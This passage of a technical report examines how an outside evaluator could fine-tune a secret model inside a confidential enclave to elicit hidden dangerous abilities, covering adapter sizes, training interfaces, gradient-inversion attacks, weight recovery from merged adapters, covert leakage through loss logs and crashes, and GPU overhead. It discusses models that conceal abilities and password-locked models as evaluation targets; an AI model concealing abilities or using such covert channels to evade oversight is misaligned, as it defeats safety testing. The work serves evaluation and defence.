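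Suppose the institute trains a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on the query and value matrices of each attention layer. The rank is the inner width of the adapter's two thin matrices. The query matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, so its adapter has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters. The value matrix is 8,192 by 1,024, so its adapter has 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456. Over 80 layers, this comes to 32.8 million parameters, or 66 MB. The other sizes below assume that the 300 solutions have 2,000 tokens each, or 600,000 in all.

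| Object | Size |
|---|---|
| All weights | 141 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 66 MB |
| Adapter gradient, each step | 66 MB |
| Adam's two averages for the adapter, at four bytes per number | 262 MB |
| 600,000 tokens, at four bytes each | 2.4 MB |
| Log-probabilities of those tokens, at four bytes each | 2.4 MB |
| Log-probabilities of every possible token at all 600,000 positions, at two bytes each | 154 GB |
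| Pass/fail results on 1,000 questions | 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes |

"Model outputs" can therefore mean very different amounts of data. Storing one number per token makes a small file, but the full output has 128,256 numbers per token, one for each vocabulary entry, and for the same text it takes more space than the model. An agreement that lets the evaluator see "log-probabilities" should state how many per token.

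The adapter is less than a two-thousandth the size of the weights, but it is 27 times the size of the training set, so it is large enough to contain the institute's solutions. The pass/fail results are too small to hold more than a sentence or two of text.

### The three arrangements

The owner's software has to do the heavy computation in almost any workable arrangement. A generic trainer would need the layers and their dimensions as input, which are part of what the owner is hiding, and it would probably run slowly on a design it wasn't written for. The parties can still arrange the work in three ways, which differ in what the evaluator's training code must do.

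In open owner-run training, the owner trains on its own systems, where its staff can read the evaluator's data. The institute would write no training code. It would deliver the 300 solutions and a page of instructions. For reinforcement learning, it would either hand over the grader or run it as a separate service that returns only scores. Companies already sell something similar. Charnock and colleagues mention GPT-4o, which users can fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

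In enclosed owner-run training, the owner's code trains the model inside the enclave, where it can read the evaluator's data but can't send it to the owner's staff. The institute delivers much the same files, but has to prepare them more carefully. If one solution is too long for the trainer, the run may stop, and the owner's engineers can't open the file to see why. They may not even be able to read the error message, since it could quote the solution. The institute would need a program that checks its files beforehand, and error codes that contain no text from them.

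In evaluator-directed training, the evaluator chooses the data, loss and training steps through a narrow interface, and the owner's software runs the training. The evaluator has to write and maintain its own training loop, so it needs staff who know how to train models. But it can choose each step after seeing the result of the last, without explaining its reasons to the owner.

In all three cases, the owner's code reads the evaluator's tokens. Enclosing that code is the only way to keep the tokens from the owner's staff, even when the evaluator directs the training. A narrow interface on the owner's ordinary servers would hide the institute's loop and grader, but anyone with access to those servers could read the institute's solutions.

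### Settings, operations or a full script

The narrowest interface is a fixed training procedure with adjustable settings. The owner supplies the trainer, and the evaluator chooses the step size, the number of passes over the data and the rank of the adapter, within agreed limits. This is easy for the owner to accept because it receives only data and a few numbers.

The evaluator, however, has to choose training settings for a model it can't inspect, and could get them badly wrong. Thinking Machines warns that LoRA needs a much larger step size than full fine-tuning. Its tool gave a factor of 128 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. People often miss this when they adapt their code to LoRA, and conclude that LoRA works poorly. An evaluator who made the same mistake might conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

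Tinker gives the customer smaller pieces to work with. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists the main operations:

- `forward_backward` takes data and a loss function, computes the gradients and adds them to any that are already waiting;
- `optim_step` uses the waiting gradients to update the model;
- `sample` generates text from the trained model;
- other functions save and load the weights and optimizer state.

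The customer's loop runs on an ordinary computer without graphics chips. To train on batches of 30 solutions for three passes, the institute's loop would call `forward_backward` and `optim_step` 30 times each. Between calls, the institute could sample answers to its development tasks, save a promising version, or switch from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, whereas a fixed recipe would allow these steps only if the owner had thought of them in advance.

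The institute could also debug its loop before the enclave starts. Switching models in Tinker requires changing only one string in the customer's code, so the institute could write the whole program using an open-weight model and then switch to the secret one. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe already lets an owner supply a mock model for such testing. Testing in advance would be especially useful for tasks with tools, which need more software around the model.

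Parts of Tinker would have to change for a confidential model. Customers can download the weights they have trained, which is reasonable when the base model is public. If the model is secret, the download would give the institute an adapter computed from the owner's weights, so the owner would want to remove that function or encrypt its output. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page also says that `forward_backward` returns gradients, whereas the company's earlier documentation lists only log-probabilities and the loss. An enclave version would have to specify whether the evaluator receives gradients, since the evaluator's loop can work without them.

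Tinker, Thinking Machines' service, trains only LoRA adapters, which probably won't limit the institute much. As a rough rule, the company expects LoRA to match full fine-tuning on a small dataset if the adapter has at least as many parameters as there are tokens to learn. The rank-16 adapter has 33 million parameters for at most 600,000 tokens. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to favour LoRA, but full fine-tuning also did little better than LoRA on MMLU in tests by Niyigaba and colleagues.

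The newer elicitation methods work on activations or attention heads. To use them, an evaluator would need either operations that Tinker lacks or permission to run its own full script with access to the weights. A full script can do anything the hardware allows, including copying the weights into any file that leaves the enclave.

Restricting egress to final scores makes it much harder for a script to smuggle out the model's weights. If each run released 125 bytes of pass/fail results, smuggling out the 141 GB of weights in Llama-3.3-70B would take over a billion runs. Smaller secrets could still get out easily. The model's hidden size, number of layers and the width of its largest matrices take only 36 bits in total, and a script could encode them by making the model fail chosen questions. The owner would therefore want to read the script, which would reveal the institute's methods. Low-level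 operations seem a better choice for the institute.

### Why a custom loss is the hard case

The built-in losses cover imitation and the usual kinds of reinforcement learning, but an evaluator may want a different one. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* gives the example of a multiple-choice question where the loss compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the correct answer is B. The four add up to 0.20, so B's share is 0.25 and the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. This trains the model to choose among the letters without training it to answer with a letter.

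Computing this loss takes the evaluator's formula and the owner's model outputs in the same place. Either the outputs go to the evaluator's code, or the code goes to the owner's compartment. Tinker can do it both ways, and the usual way is to send the outputs. It relies on the chain rule. Write *L* for the loss, *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* for each log-probability and *θ* for the weights being trained. Then

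∂*L*/∂*θ* = Σ (∂*L*/∂*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*) (∂*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*/∂*θ*).

The evaluator's code can work out ∂*L*/∂*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* from its formula and the log-probabilities, without the model. The owner's code can work out ∂*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*/∂*θ* from the model, without the formula. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The evaluator's code sends the tokens.
2. The owner's code runs the model and returns the log-probabilities.
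3. The evaluator's code computes the loss and sends back one number, *g<sub>i</sub>* = ∂*L*/∂*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, for each log-probability.
4. The owner's code runs the model again, forms the sum Σ *g<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub>* with the *g<sub>i</sub>* held fixed, and computes the gradient of that sum.

The result is exactly the gradient of the original loss, so training loses no accuracy. Running the model an extra time increases computation by half, and Thinking Machines says the way its system schedules work can make a step take up to three times as long. Fireworks AI, another provider, documents the same exchange.

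In the multiple-choice example, the owner receives the numbers 0.50, −0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The only negative one belongs to B, which exposes the correct answer to the owner's code. Someone who saw many such sets of numbers could probably reconstruct a formula this simple. The evaluator's program stays hidden, along with any data that only the loss uses. According to Thinking Machines, the server receives only the target tokens and their weights, while other fields, such as a preferred probability for each answer, stay with the customer.

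The owner exposes the model's log-probabilities to the evaluator's code. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used such outputs to recover a model's hidden size. An owner could reduce this risk by limiting how many log-probabilities the code may request. An enclave should also help, because the log-probabilities go to the evaluator's compartment, and the evaluator's staff see only what the egress rules let out.

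Tinker can also run some custom losses on the server, in a single pass and with the data sent unchanged. This avoids the extra computation, but in an enclave it would put the evaluator's formula in the owner's compartment and run an outsider's program next to the weights. A loss that pushes activations towards some value would be hard to run elsewhere, because it can't be computed from log-probabilities alone, and sending the activations of all 80 layers would take about 1.3 MB per token.

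On Charnock and colleagues' scale of access, the middle level, grey-box access, includes fine-tuning on custom data, and the deepest level, white-box access, includes custom losses. (Their text is not entirely consistent, since its opening definition of white-box access includes fine-tuning in general.) Exchanging log-probabilities doesn't fit neatly into either level. It lets the evaluator use custom losses, which is a white-box power, but the evaluator receives only log-probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box. The activations and gradients, which they say make white-box access the riskiest level, can stay with the owner.

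The classification could matter in practice because Charnock and colleagues link grey-box access to the EU code's "state of the art" standard and white-box access to its "more innovative" one. An owner that treats every custom loss as white-box may refuse a request it could satisfy by releasing a few log-probabilities per token.

### Redacting code

If the evaluator's loss runs in the owner's compartment, the owner needs some assurance about code it may not be allowed to read. Trask and colleagues' proposed redaction scheme, with its list of approved functions, could provide it. They reason that any secret program breaks down into elementary steps that are not secret, and that if none of these steps can send data out, no combination of them can either. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden passages, and each party reads the rest before approving it.

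A custom loss suits this scheme well because it is typically a few lines of arithmetic on two lists of numbers, and it doesn't need access to files or a network.

The automatic check is important because approval alone doesn't restrict what code can do. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a flaw in versions of OpenMined's PySyft software up to 0.9.5. Once someone had approved code, the server ran it without checking for dangerous operations or properly isolating it. The Gemini pilot used the later 0.10 series.

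It is harder to say whether redaction could cover the owner's whole training program, and the pilots did not test this. Computing gradients and running Adam use the same kind of arithmetic as running the model, so the list of permitted operations would not need to grow much for them. Communication between chips is more difficult to permit, because the list is meant to stop the code from sending data. Llama-3.3-70B's weights take up 141 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on the pilot's single graphics chip, and training needs further memory. The software would have to split the model across several chips and pass data between them, so the list would have to permit sending to other chips within the attested system and nowhere else. Trask and colleagues name multi-machine clusters as future work. They also could not remove Google's proprietary components from the serving code, and a training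 program probably contains more of them.

Even a perfect list would control only where the data can go directly. Running a model in an enclave doesn't change its weights, but training one can use the same permitted arithmetic to write the institute's solutions into an adapter, which someone might later export. Hidden training code could also multiply every gradient by zero, which the list would permit, and the institute would see a model that fine-tuning failed to improve. Redaction therefore has to be combined with control over what happens to the adapter and some check on the quality of the training.

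### Splitting the model

In the arrangements described so far, the owner's code reads the evaluator's examples. The parties could try to prevent this by splitting the model between their compartments. The evaluator's compartment would hold the beginning of the network, which turns tokens into activations, and the end, which turns activations into log-probabilities. The owner's compartment would hold everything in between, including the adapter. The tokens and the loss would then stay in the evaluator's compartment.

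For Llama-3.3-70B, the institute would need at least the table that converts tokens to activations and the matrix that converts activations back, and perhaps one layer as well. All three together have about 3 billion parameters, or 5.9 GB. For each token, the institute would send the owner 8,192 activations, receive 8,192 back, and then send 8,192 gradient values. At two bytes per number, one pass over the 600,000 tokens would move about 29 GB.

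This kind of split doesn't reduce accuracy, because the two compartments together do the same arithmetic as an undivided model. But it protects the text poorly. If the institute held only the conversion tables, each set of activations it sent would match one row of a table that the owner also has, so the owner's code could look up the token. If the institute also held the first layer or two, the owner's code could run guesses through its own copy of those layers and compare the results with what the institute sent. The split would also put about 4% of the owner's weights in the institute's compartment.

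Offsite-tuning, a technique for training a model without exchanging the full model or the data, avoids the constant traffic by training with an approximate version of the model. The owner sends the evaluator a few layers from each end of the model and a compressed stand-in for the middle, which it can make by leaving out some of the middle layers. The evaluator trains the end layers on its own premises, with the stand-in between them, and returns them to the owner, who attaches them to the real middle layers. The owner does not receive the examples, only the layers trained on them.

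Training with a stand-in reduces accuracy. The end layers adapt to the stand-in, so part of what they learn may not carry over to the real model. Heavier compression will usually make this worse, while lighter compression reveals more of the model to the institute. If the institute trained two layers at each end of Llama-3.3-70B and the owner dropped every other layer from the middle, the institute would still receive 76 GB of the 141 GB.

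The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for a capability test than for most commercial uses, because it could make a dangerous model look safe. A stand-in with half its layers missing may also have lost the hidden ability, or whatever conceals it, and then the training would have no ability to reveal or no concealment to remove. If the owner and evaluator have a working enclave, they gain little by accepting these problems. Offsite-tuning makes more sense when they have no enclave, the owner is willing to give away a degraded copy, and the evaluator would accept a score that may be too low.

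## What do gradients, adapters and training logs give away?

Ordinary training never requires gradients to leave the owner's compartment, but the institute might ask for them to debug its training loop, or the owner's engineers might save them in a log. Training computes each gradient from the institute's text and the owner's weights, so someone who has the gradient and knows either the text or the weights can often work out a good deal about the other.

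### The leak in one layer

Take a single linear layer, *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the input, *W* the weights and *y* the output. Let *d* be the output error, a list showing how the loss changes with each number in *y*. The chain rule gives two gradients:

∂*L*/∂*W* = *d* *x*ᵀ and ∂*L*/∂*x* = *W*ᵀ*d*,

where ᵀ turns rows into columns and columns into rows. Training uses the weight gradient, on the left, to update the layer, and it contains the input. Training passes the input gradient, on the right, back to the previous layer, and it contains the weights.

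Suppose the input to *W* is (3, 1) and the output error is (0.5, −1). The gradient of *W* then has rows 0.5 × (3, 1) = (1.5, 0.5) and −1 × (3, 1) = (−3, −1). Both rows are multiples of the input, so anyone who sees the gradient can work out the input up to a scale factor. In a language model's first layer, the input comes from a table with one entry per token, so this is normally enough to identify the token.

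The input gradient in this example, (0.5, 0), reveals little about *W* by itself. But someone who can choose *d* can read *W* one row at a time. An error of (1, 0) returns the first row, (1, 2), and an error of (0, 1) returns the second, (0, 1). Reading an isolated 8,192 by 8,192 matrix this way would take 8,192 requests.

With an adapter, the layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *BAx*. Training leaves *W* alone and needs only

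∂*L*/∂*B* = *d* (*Ax*)ᵀ and ∂*L*/∂*A* = (*B*ᵀ*d*) *x*ᵀ.

Let *A* be the single row (1, −1) and *B* the column (1, 2), and keep the same input and error. Then *Ax* = 2, so the gradient of *B* is (1, −2). *B*ᵀ*d* is −1.5, so the gradient of *A* is (−4.5, −1.5), again a multiple of the input. LoRA usually starts with *B* at zero, so the first gradient of *A* is also zero, and *A*'s gradient starts to expose the input only after the first update.

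What a gradient reveals depends on what its reader already knows. The owner's staff know the model, so they can use a weight gradient to recover the institute's text. The owner's code has the tokens anyway, so this becomes a risk only when a gradient reaches a log that staff can open. The institute, which already has the text, can use gradients to learn about the model. Beyond the first layer, the input *x* is an activation that the owner's weights produced, and the input gradient contains the weights directly. A deep network mixes many layers together, so the institute couldn't simply read off rows of the weights, but the gradients would help it fit a copy of the model.

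A custom loss makes this worse because the institute chooses the multipliers that determine the error. It could set all but one to zero and study a single token. The owner can accept such multipliers but shouldn't return the gradients computed from them.

### Recovering text from gradients

Most of the evidence comes from federated learning, in which many users train a shared model by sending gradients to a server without sending their data. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), Zhu and colleagues were the first to show that an attack developed for images could also recover part of a language model's training text. Their 2019 method starts with made-up inputs and adjusts them until they produce the observed gradient. The method is slow and unreliable for text because each adjusted input has to end up as a real token. LAMP, a successor,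 recovered less than 10% of the words in batches of eight short sentences when tested on GPT-2, a small language model.

*DAGER* (Petrov et al., 2024) replaced the guessing with algebra. A batch's weight gradient is the sum of *d<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*ᵀ over its tokens, so each row is a mixture of the inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has input dimensions, these mixtures fill only part of the available space, and DAGER checks whether each candidate token lies in that part. In three dimensions, for example, two tokens define a plane, and a token that wasn't in the batch would lie in it only by coincidence. With three tokens, the mixtures usually fill the whole space, so every candidate passes.

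The attack checks every token in the vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer and keeps those that fit. It then rebuilds the sentences one token at a time, checking each extension against the second layer's gradient. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or know anything about the text beforehand.

With Llama-2 7B, whose layers are 4,096 wide, DAGER recovered at least 98% of the words from batches of 128 short texts. With GPT-2, whose layers are only 768 wide, it recovered at least 98% from batches of 32, but on film reviews recovery fell to 3% at 64 texts and to zero at 128. Larger models therefore leak more, because their wider layers can hold more tokens before the mixtures fill the space.

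For full fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B, which has a width of 8,192, the limit would be about four of the institute's 2,000-token solutions, and a batch of thirty would far exceed it. But elicitation often works with very few demonstrations, and the blue team in the auditing games mostly trained on one. The training runs that elicit an ability with the fewest demonstrations also produce the gradients that are easiest to read.

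### Adapters and added noise

An adapter's gradient has fewer rows than a full gradient, so it exposes fewer tokens. DAGER still recovered about 94–95% of the text with adapters of rank 256. However, *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that the attack works only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. At rank 16, a single 2,000-token solution is 125 times the limit.

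That protection may not last through a whole run. The inputs to the first layer stay the same every time the model trains on the same solution, but the mixtures change with the adapter. Each step supplies up to 16 new mixtures per matrix, so a log of 125 steps might contain enough mixtures to separate all 2,000 tokens. This attack follows from the algebra but is untested, and successive mixtures may be too similar for it to work in practice.

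Sami and colleagues avoid the rank limit by having the server tamper with the base model and the adapter before training. They design each layer so that each column of *B* has a gradient dominated by one chosen token, and use several layers to collect more tokens. The owner supplies the base weights in an evaluation, so it could try this. But the tampering makes the model unusable for ordinary purposes. Sami and colleagues argue that users might not notice, since training often runs in the background overnight. An institute that tests the model before training would notice at once, provided the owner can't swap the weights after the test.

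Adding random noise to the gradient defeats DAGER completely, because its check depends on exact arithmetic. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) made the attack more robust by searching for the inputs that come closest to fitting, using up to fifteen layers. The table shows the percentage overlap between the recovered and original tokens for Gemma-3-4B on 16-token texts. The noise figures are the standard deviation of the random number added to each gradient entry.

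| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise 0.00001 | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 71 |
| 2 | 99 | 90 | 50 | 38 |
| 4 | 99 | 93 | 42 | 28 |
| 8 | 92 | 84 | 28 | 19 |

Noise protects a batch of eight texts much better than a single text. Recovery depends on how the tokens are divided among texts as well as how many there are. At a noise level of 0.00005, the attack recovered 91% of one 128-token text but only 40% of eight 16-token texts, which have the same total number of tokens. Storing gradients at lower precision, as training software often does, barely helped, reducing recovery from 99% to 94% in a batch of four.

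These texts are far shorter than an attack plan, and the method loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the layer's width. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a gradient from a small batch as less sensitive than the text itself.

### What a finished adapter discloses

The shape of an adapter reveals part of the model's architecture. In the rank-16 example for Llama-3.3-70B, the longer dimensions of the adapter matrices are the hidden size and the width of the values, and counting the matrices gives the number of layers. An owner who wants to keep these numbers secret can't release the adapter, even if training failed completely.

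The values inside the adapter depend on the institute's examples. Petrov and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 16 film-review sentences for ten passes, in batches of four, and recovered 95% of the words from the total change in the weights. An adapter would probably reveal less. At rank 16, its first matrix has only 16 rows however long training lasts, and the Adam optimizer rescales every number separately, which disturbs the pattern the attack relies on. Saving a checkpoint after every step would undo much of this protection, since the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints is that step's update.

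Other attacks, called membership inference, only try to determine whether a particular text was in the training set. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen such attacks on adapters, some of which compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. The owner has both models, so it could use these attacks to check whether a leaked document was one of the institute's solutions. More passes over the training data make this easier. In *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026), the attack scored 0.61 after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 after five, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

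*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the original and fine-tuned weights to pick public documents that would have a similar training effect to the original data. On a news-classification task, a model trained on the chosen documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. This method could show the owner roughly what the institute was testing, though it doesn't recover the original text. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) used the size of the numbers in adapters trained on an image generator to estimate how many training images were used, with an average error of 0.36 images.

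Some evidence suggests that adapters memorise less than fully fine-tuned models. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA reduced copying of training text to almost nothing in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, while full fine-tuning carried a significantly higher risk. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation increases with the adapter's rank and then levels off. A low rank is therefore a sensible precaution, but memorisation is most likely when training repeats the same text, and elicitation may involve dozens of passes over one demonstration.

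The owner risks more if someone merges the adapter into the base weights and releases the result. The merged copy contains *W* + *BA* for the trained matrices and the untouched base weights everywhere else, so whoever gets a copy has a working model. Anyone who also has the adapter can subtract *BA* to recover *W* exactly.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several merged copies are enough without the adapters. All the copies share the same *W*, and each differs from it by a matrix of low rank. The method works as follows:

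1. Average the copies to get a first guess at *W*.
2. Subtract the guess from each copy, and keep only the part of the difference that a low-rank adapter could explain.
3. Remove that part from each copy and average again to get a better guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

Five copies were enough to recover the weights of an image classifier and an image generator. For Mistral-7B, a language model, Horwitz and colleagues used twelve copies after supervised fine-tuning and eight after a further stage of training on human preferences. The typical error per weight was below a hundred-millionth, and the calculation took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The attack also worked when the adapters had different, unknown ranks. They knew of no defence, but hoped a change to training might one day make the number of copies needed impractically large. An evaluator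 doing thirty runs from the same base weights would produce more than enough copies, so no merged model should leave the enclave.

### Loss curves, timing and error messages

Training logs are much smaller than gradients, and what they give away depends on how detailed they are. From a loss curve with one number per step, the owner's staff can learn how many steps the institute took and how predictable its solutions were. The curve can't reproduce a solution by accident, but hidden training code could use it to send one deliberately. If the log prints each loss to eight digits and only the first two matter, the other six can encode any of a million values, more than enough to identify one token from Llama-3.3-70B's vocabulary. Thirty steps would be enough to send about a sentence, and a reinforcement-learning run of several thousand steps could send a whole solution. Rounding the loss to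 two digits removes most of the room for hidden data and loses little useful information.

Logging a number for every token is far riskier, because the log is then about as large as the training text. Only the institute should receive it, and the owner still has to limit the log-probabilities it contains.

Each training step takes longer when the model processes more text, so the owner's staff could use the timing to estimate the length of each solution. In reinforcement learning, they could also see how long the simulated plant takes to respond. The institute could use the timing to estimate the size of the model. Padding every example to the same length and releasing results on a fixed schedule would hide most of this, but padding wastes computation. If most solutions have 2,000 tokens and one has 8,000, padding them all to 8,000 roughly quadruples the work.

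Error codes keep the institute's text out of error messages. A crash file may contain everything in memory, including the weights, so the enclave should discard it. Hidden code could still trigger a crash to signal one fact per run, such as whether a certain word appears in the data. Capping restarts limits how much can leak this way.

### Closing the channels

The simplest defence is to compute and apply each gradient in the compartment that holds the weights, then delete it. This stops every attack that needs gradients, provided that checkpoints stay in that compartment too, and it barely affects accuracy or computing time. Failed runs become somewhat harder for the institute to diagnose, though it can usually do so from a rounded loss and sample answers sent to its own compartment.

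The parties can then limit egress to scores of a fixed size. The number of tasks solved out of 150 has 151 possible values, so it carries just over seven bits, and thirty runs would release about 27 bytes. Releasing the result of each task separately would take 563 bytes, which is still small but would let hidden code leak more information. With only scores released, the institute's staff can't read the model's answers, which they may need to do to tell spurious failures from real ones. The institute could write software to sort failures into a few categories inside its own compartment and release only the totals, but such software will miss failures that nobody expected.

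Gradient-free tuning limits how much of the data can get into the trained model. In the method that Labiad and colleagues propose, an optimizer generates a small change to the weights, and the software tests the changed model on the whole dataset. At each step, the optimizer receives only a yes-or-no result for whether the new version did better than the best one so far, so *b* steps can lead to at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> different final models. If there are more than 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible datasets, nobody can always tell from the model which one the institute used. After 150 steps, the model has received at most 150 bits from the data, enough to specify about nine tokens.

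This suits the two compartments fairly well. The institute's grader could make the comparison and send back one bit, so worked solutions would never enter the owner's compartment. But as in reinforcement learning, that compartment would still hold the prompts and any solutions the model produced. The limit applies only to the finished model, not to the data available to the owner's code during training.

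Gradient-free tuning learns slowly. Labiad and colleagues used it to tune a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters on 7,473 school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 2.0 percentage points after 300 steps and 3.9 after 1,200. Five passes of ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 7.9 points. Membership inference did no better than guessing. Each step also needs a full pass over the data. With 300 water-plant tasks, 300 steps would mean 90,000 attempts. At 40 commands per attempt, the simulator would have to process 3.6 million commands. Like reinforcement learning, the method has almost nothing to learn from if the model fails every task at the start. It might help with a model that nearly succeeds already, but it's a poor choice for finding a well-hidden ability.

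### Would protective noise weaken the elicitation?

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee for a model that other people will see. The training software limits the size of each example's gradient, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, the guarantee is that

P(outcome | *D*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> P(outcome | *D*′) + δ

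for every possible outcome. A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

With a single demonstration, this guarantee conflicts directly with elicitation. Let *D* contain one worked solution and *D*′ contain nothing. Suppose noise alone has a one in a thousand chance of unlocking the model. With ε = 1, training on the solution can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a thousand, leaving δ aside. The noise has to hide whether the demonstration was there, so the demonstration can't reliably make the model succeed. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out success, but it also guarantees the institute little privacy.

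The conflict eases with more examples, because the guarantee for a group weakens as the group grows. At ε = 0.5, sixteen demonstrations together can change the odds by a factor of *e*<sup>8</sup>, again nearly 3,000. Training could then teach the model what the examples have in common while hiding the details of each. But if forty of the institute's solutions use the same secret way into a controller, the model can learn it from all forty, and differential privacy won't hide it.

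Experiments differ on how much noise weakens training. In Labiad and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning with ε = 8 gained 2.1 points, about a quarter of the gain from five ordinary passes, even with thousands of examples. Kalikman and colleagues found that Gemma's accuracy on questions about its fine-tuning data hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they tested their attack. Some levels of noise may therefore stop the attack without spoiling the training. But Kalikman and colleagues added noise of a fixed size without calculating a formal guarantee, and neither experiment tried to bring out a hidden ability. Unlocking an ability may take a smaller change than teaching facts or mathematics, so it might survive more noise.

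Researchers could test this directly by training password-locked models with different amounts of noise on one, sixteen and 300 demonstrations, and measuring how much of the password gap each run recovers. Until someone does this, an evaluator who adds noise and finds no hidden ability can't tell whether the noise was the reason. If the adapter stays in the enclave and only short scores come out, the institute has little need for noise and would do better to train without it.

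## Can today's confidential hardware carry a fine-tuning run?

Keeping the gradients and the adapter inside an enclave is possible only if the enclave can train a model. The enclave evaluations published so far ran models that were already trained. The best evidence about training comes from a company that rents out confidential hardware, and it suggests that one machine with eight graphics chips (GPUs) can train an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 70% of normal speed. That test used a public model, so it did not show that two parties can keep secrets from each other while using the hardware.

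### What the enclave evaluations ran

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI ran a small trial (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). They tested GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, using one NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both the model and the questions were public stand-ins for secret ones. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the evaluation code and the outside researcher could see the model's architecture.

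The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the model. If the water-plant institute needed a new approval for each of thirty training runs, the approvals alone would take 14 hours. The institute would do better to get one training interface approved and then change only the data and settings.

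*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. A 2,000-token answer would take 18 minutes. Training a large model at anything like this speed would be hopeless.

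The design by Schnabl and colleagues includes an optional step in which the enclave compresses the model, changing its weights, and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the old and new versions. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning could take place at the same stage, but leave this for later work.

The first tests with real secrets on both sides used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google announced these pilots in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum. In one pilot, the AI-auditing non-profit AVERI used prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to look for harmful content in a Singaporean context.

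The AVERI test ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner and the evaluator agree to work together and prepare the model, prompts and code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software.
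4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions for testing.
5. Each party uploads its code and secret material, with passages blacked out if necessary.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever the parties have chosen.

The sixth step was incomplete because the evaluators had agreed to accept some of Google's serving code unseen. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. None of this suggests that the prompts leaked, but an evaluator still has to trust Google a good deal, because Google supplied the model, the machine and part of the evidence that the machine was running the right software.

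Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing overhead. They put that overhead at under 5%, but the figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from measurements of the Gemini tests. It is roughly right for serving a model on an H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured an overhead of less than 7% for typical language-model use on that generation of chips. Training has considerably more overhead and would also give the reviewers more code to read.

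Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could one day stop immediately if a model tampered with its own weights, because the fingerprint would no longer match. During a training run, this check would have to cover the base weights and leave out the adapter, which training changes.

### Why traffic between processor and GPU is expensive

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested a deeper kind of access by running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, with vllm-lens, a UK AISI tool that copies out the model's activations. The model ran on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode, on a platform supplied by Tinfoil, a company that rents out enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives Tinfoil's account of the results. Confidential mode slowed inference by 33–38% with the tool attached, compared with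 5–7% for ordinary serving. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 33.4% with the tool and 6.7% without, so the 38% seems to come from a second, unnamed model.

The difference comes from how commands and data reach the GPU, since the arithmetic inside it runs at full speed. The machine's main processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands, such as "multiply these two matrices", and generating one token takes hundreds of them. Normally the GPU fetches commands and data directly from the processor's memory. In confidential mode it can't access that memory, so the processor encrypts each item and copies it to a shared staging area, the "bounce buffer". The GPU then fetches the item from there and decrypts it.

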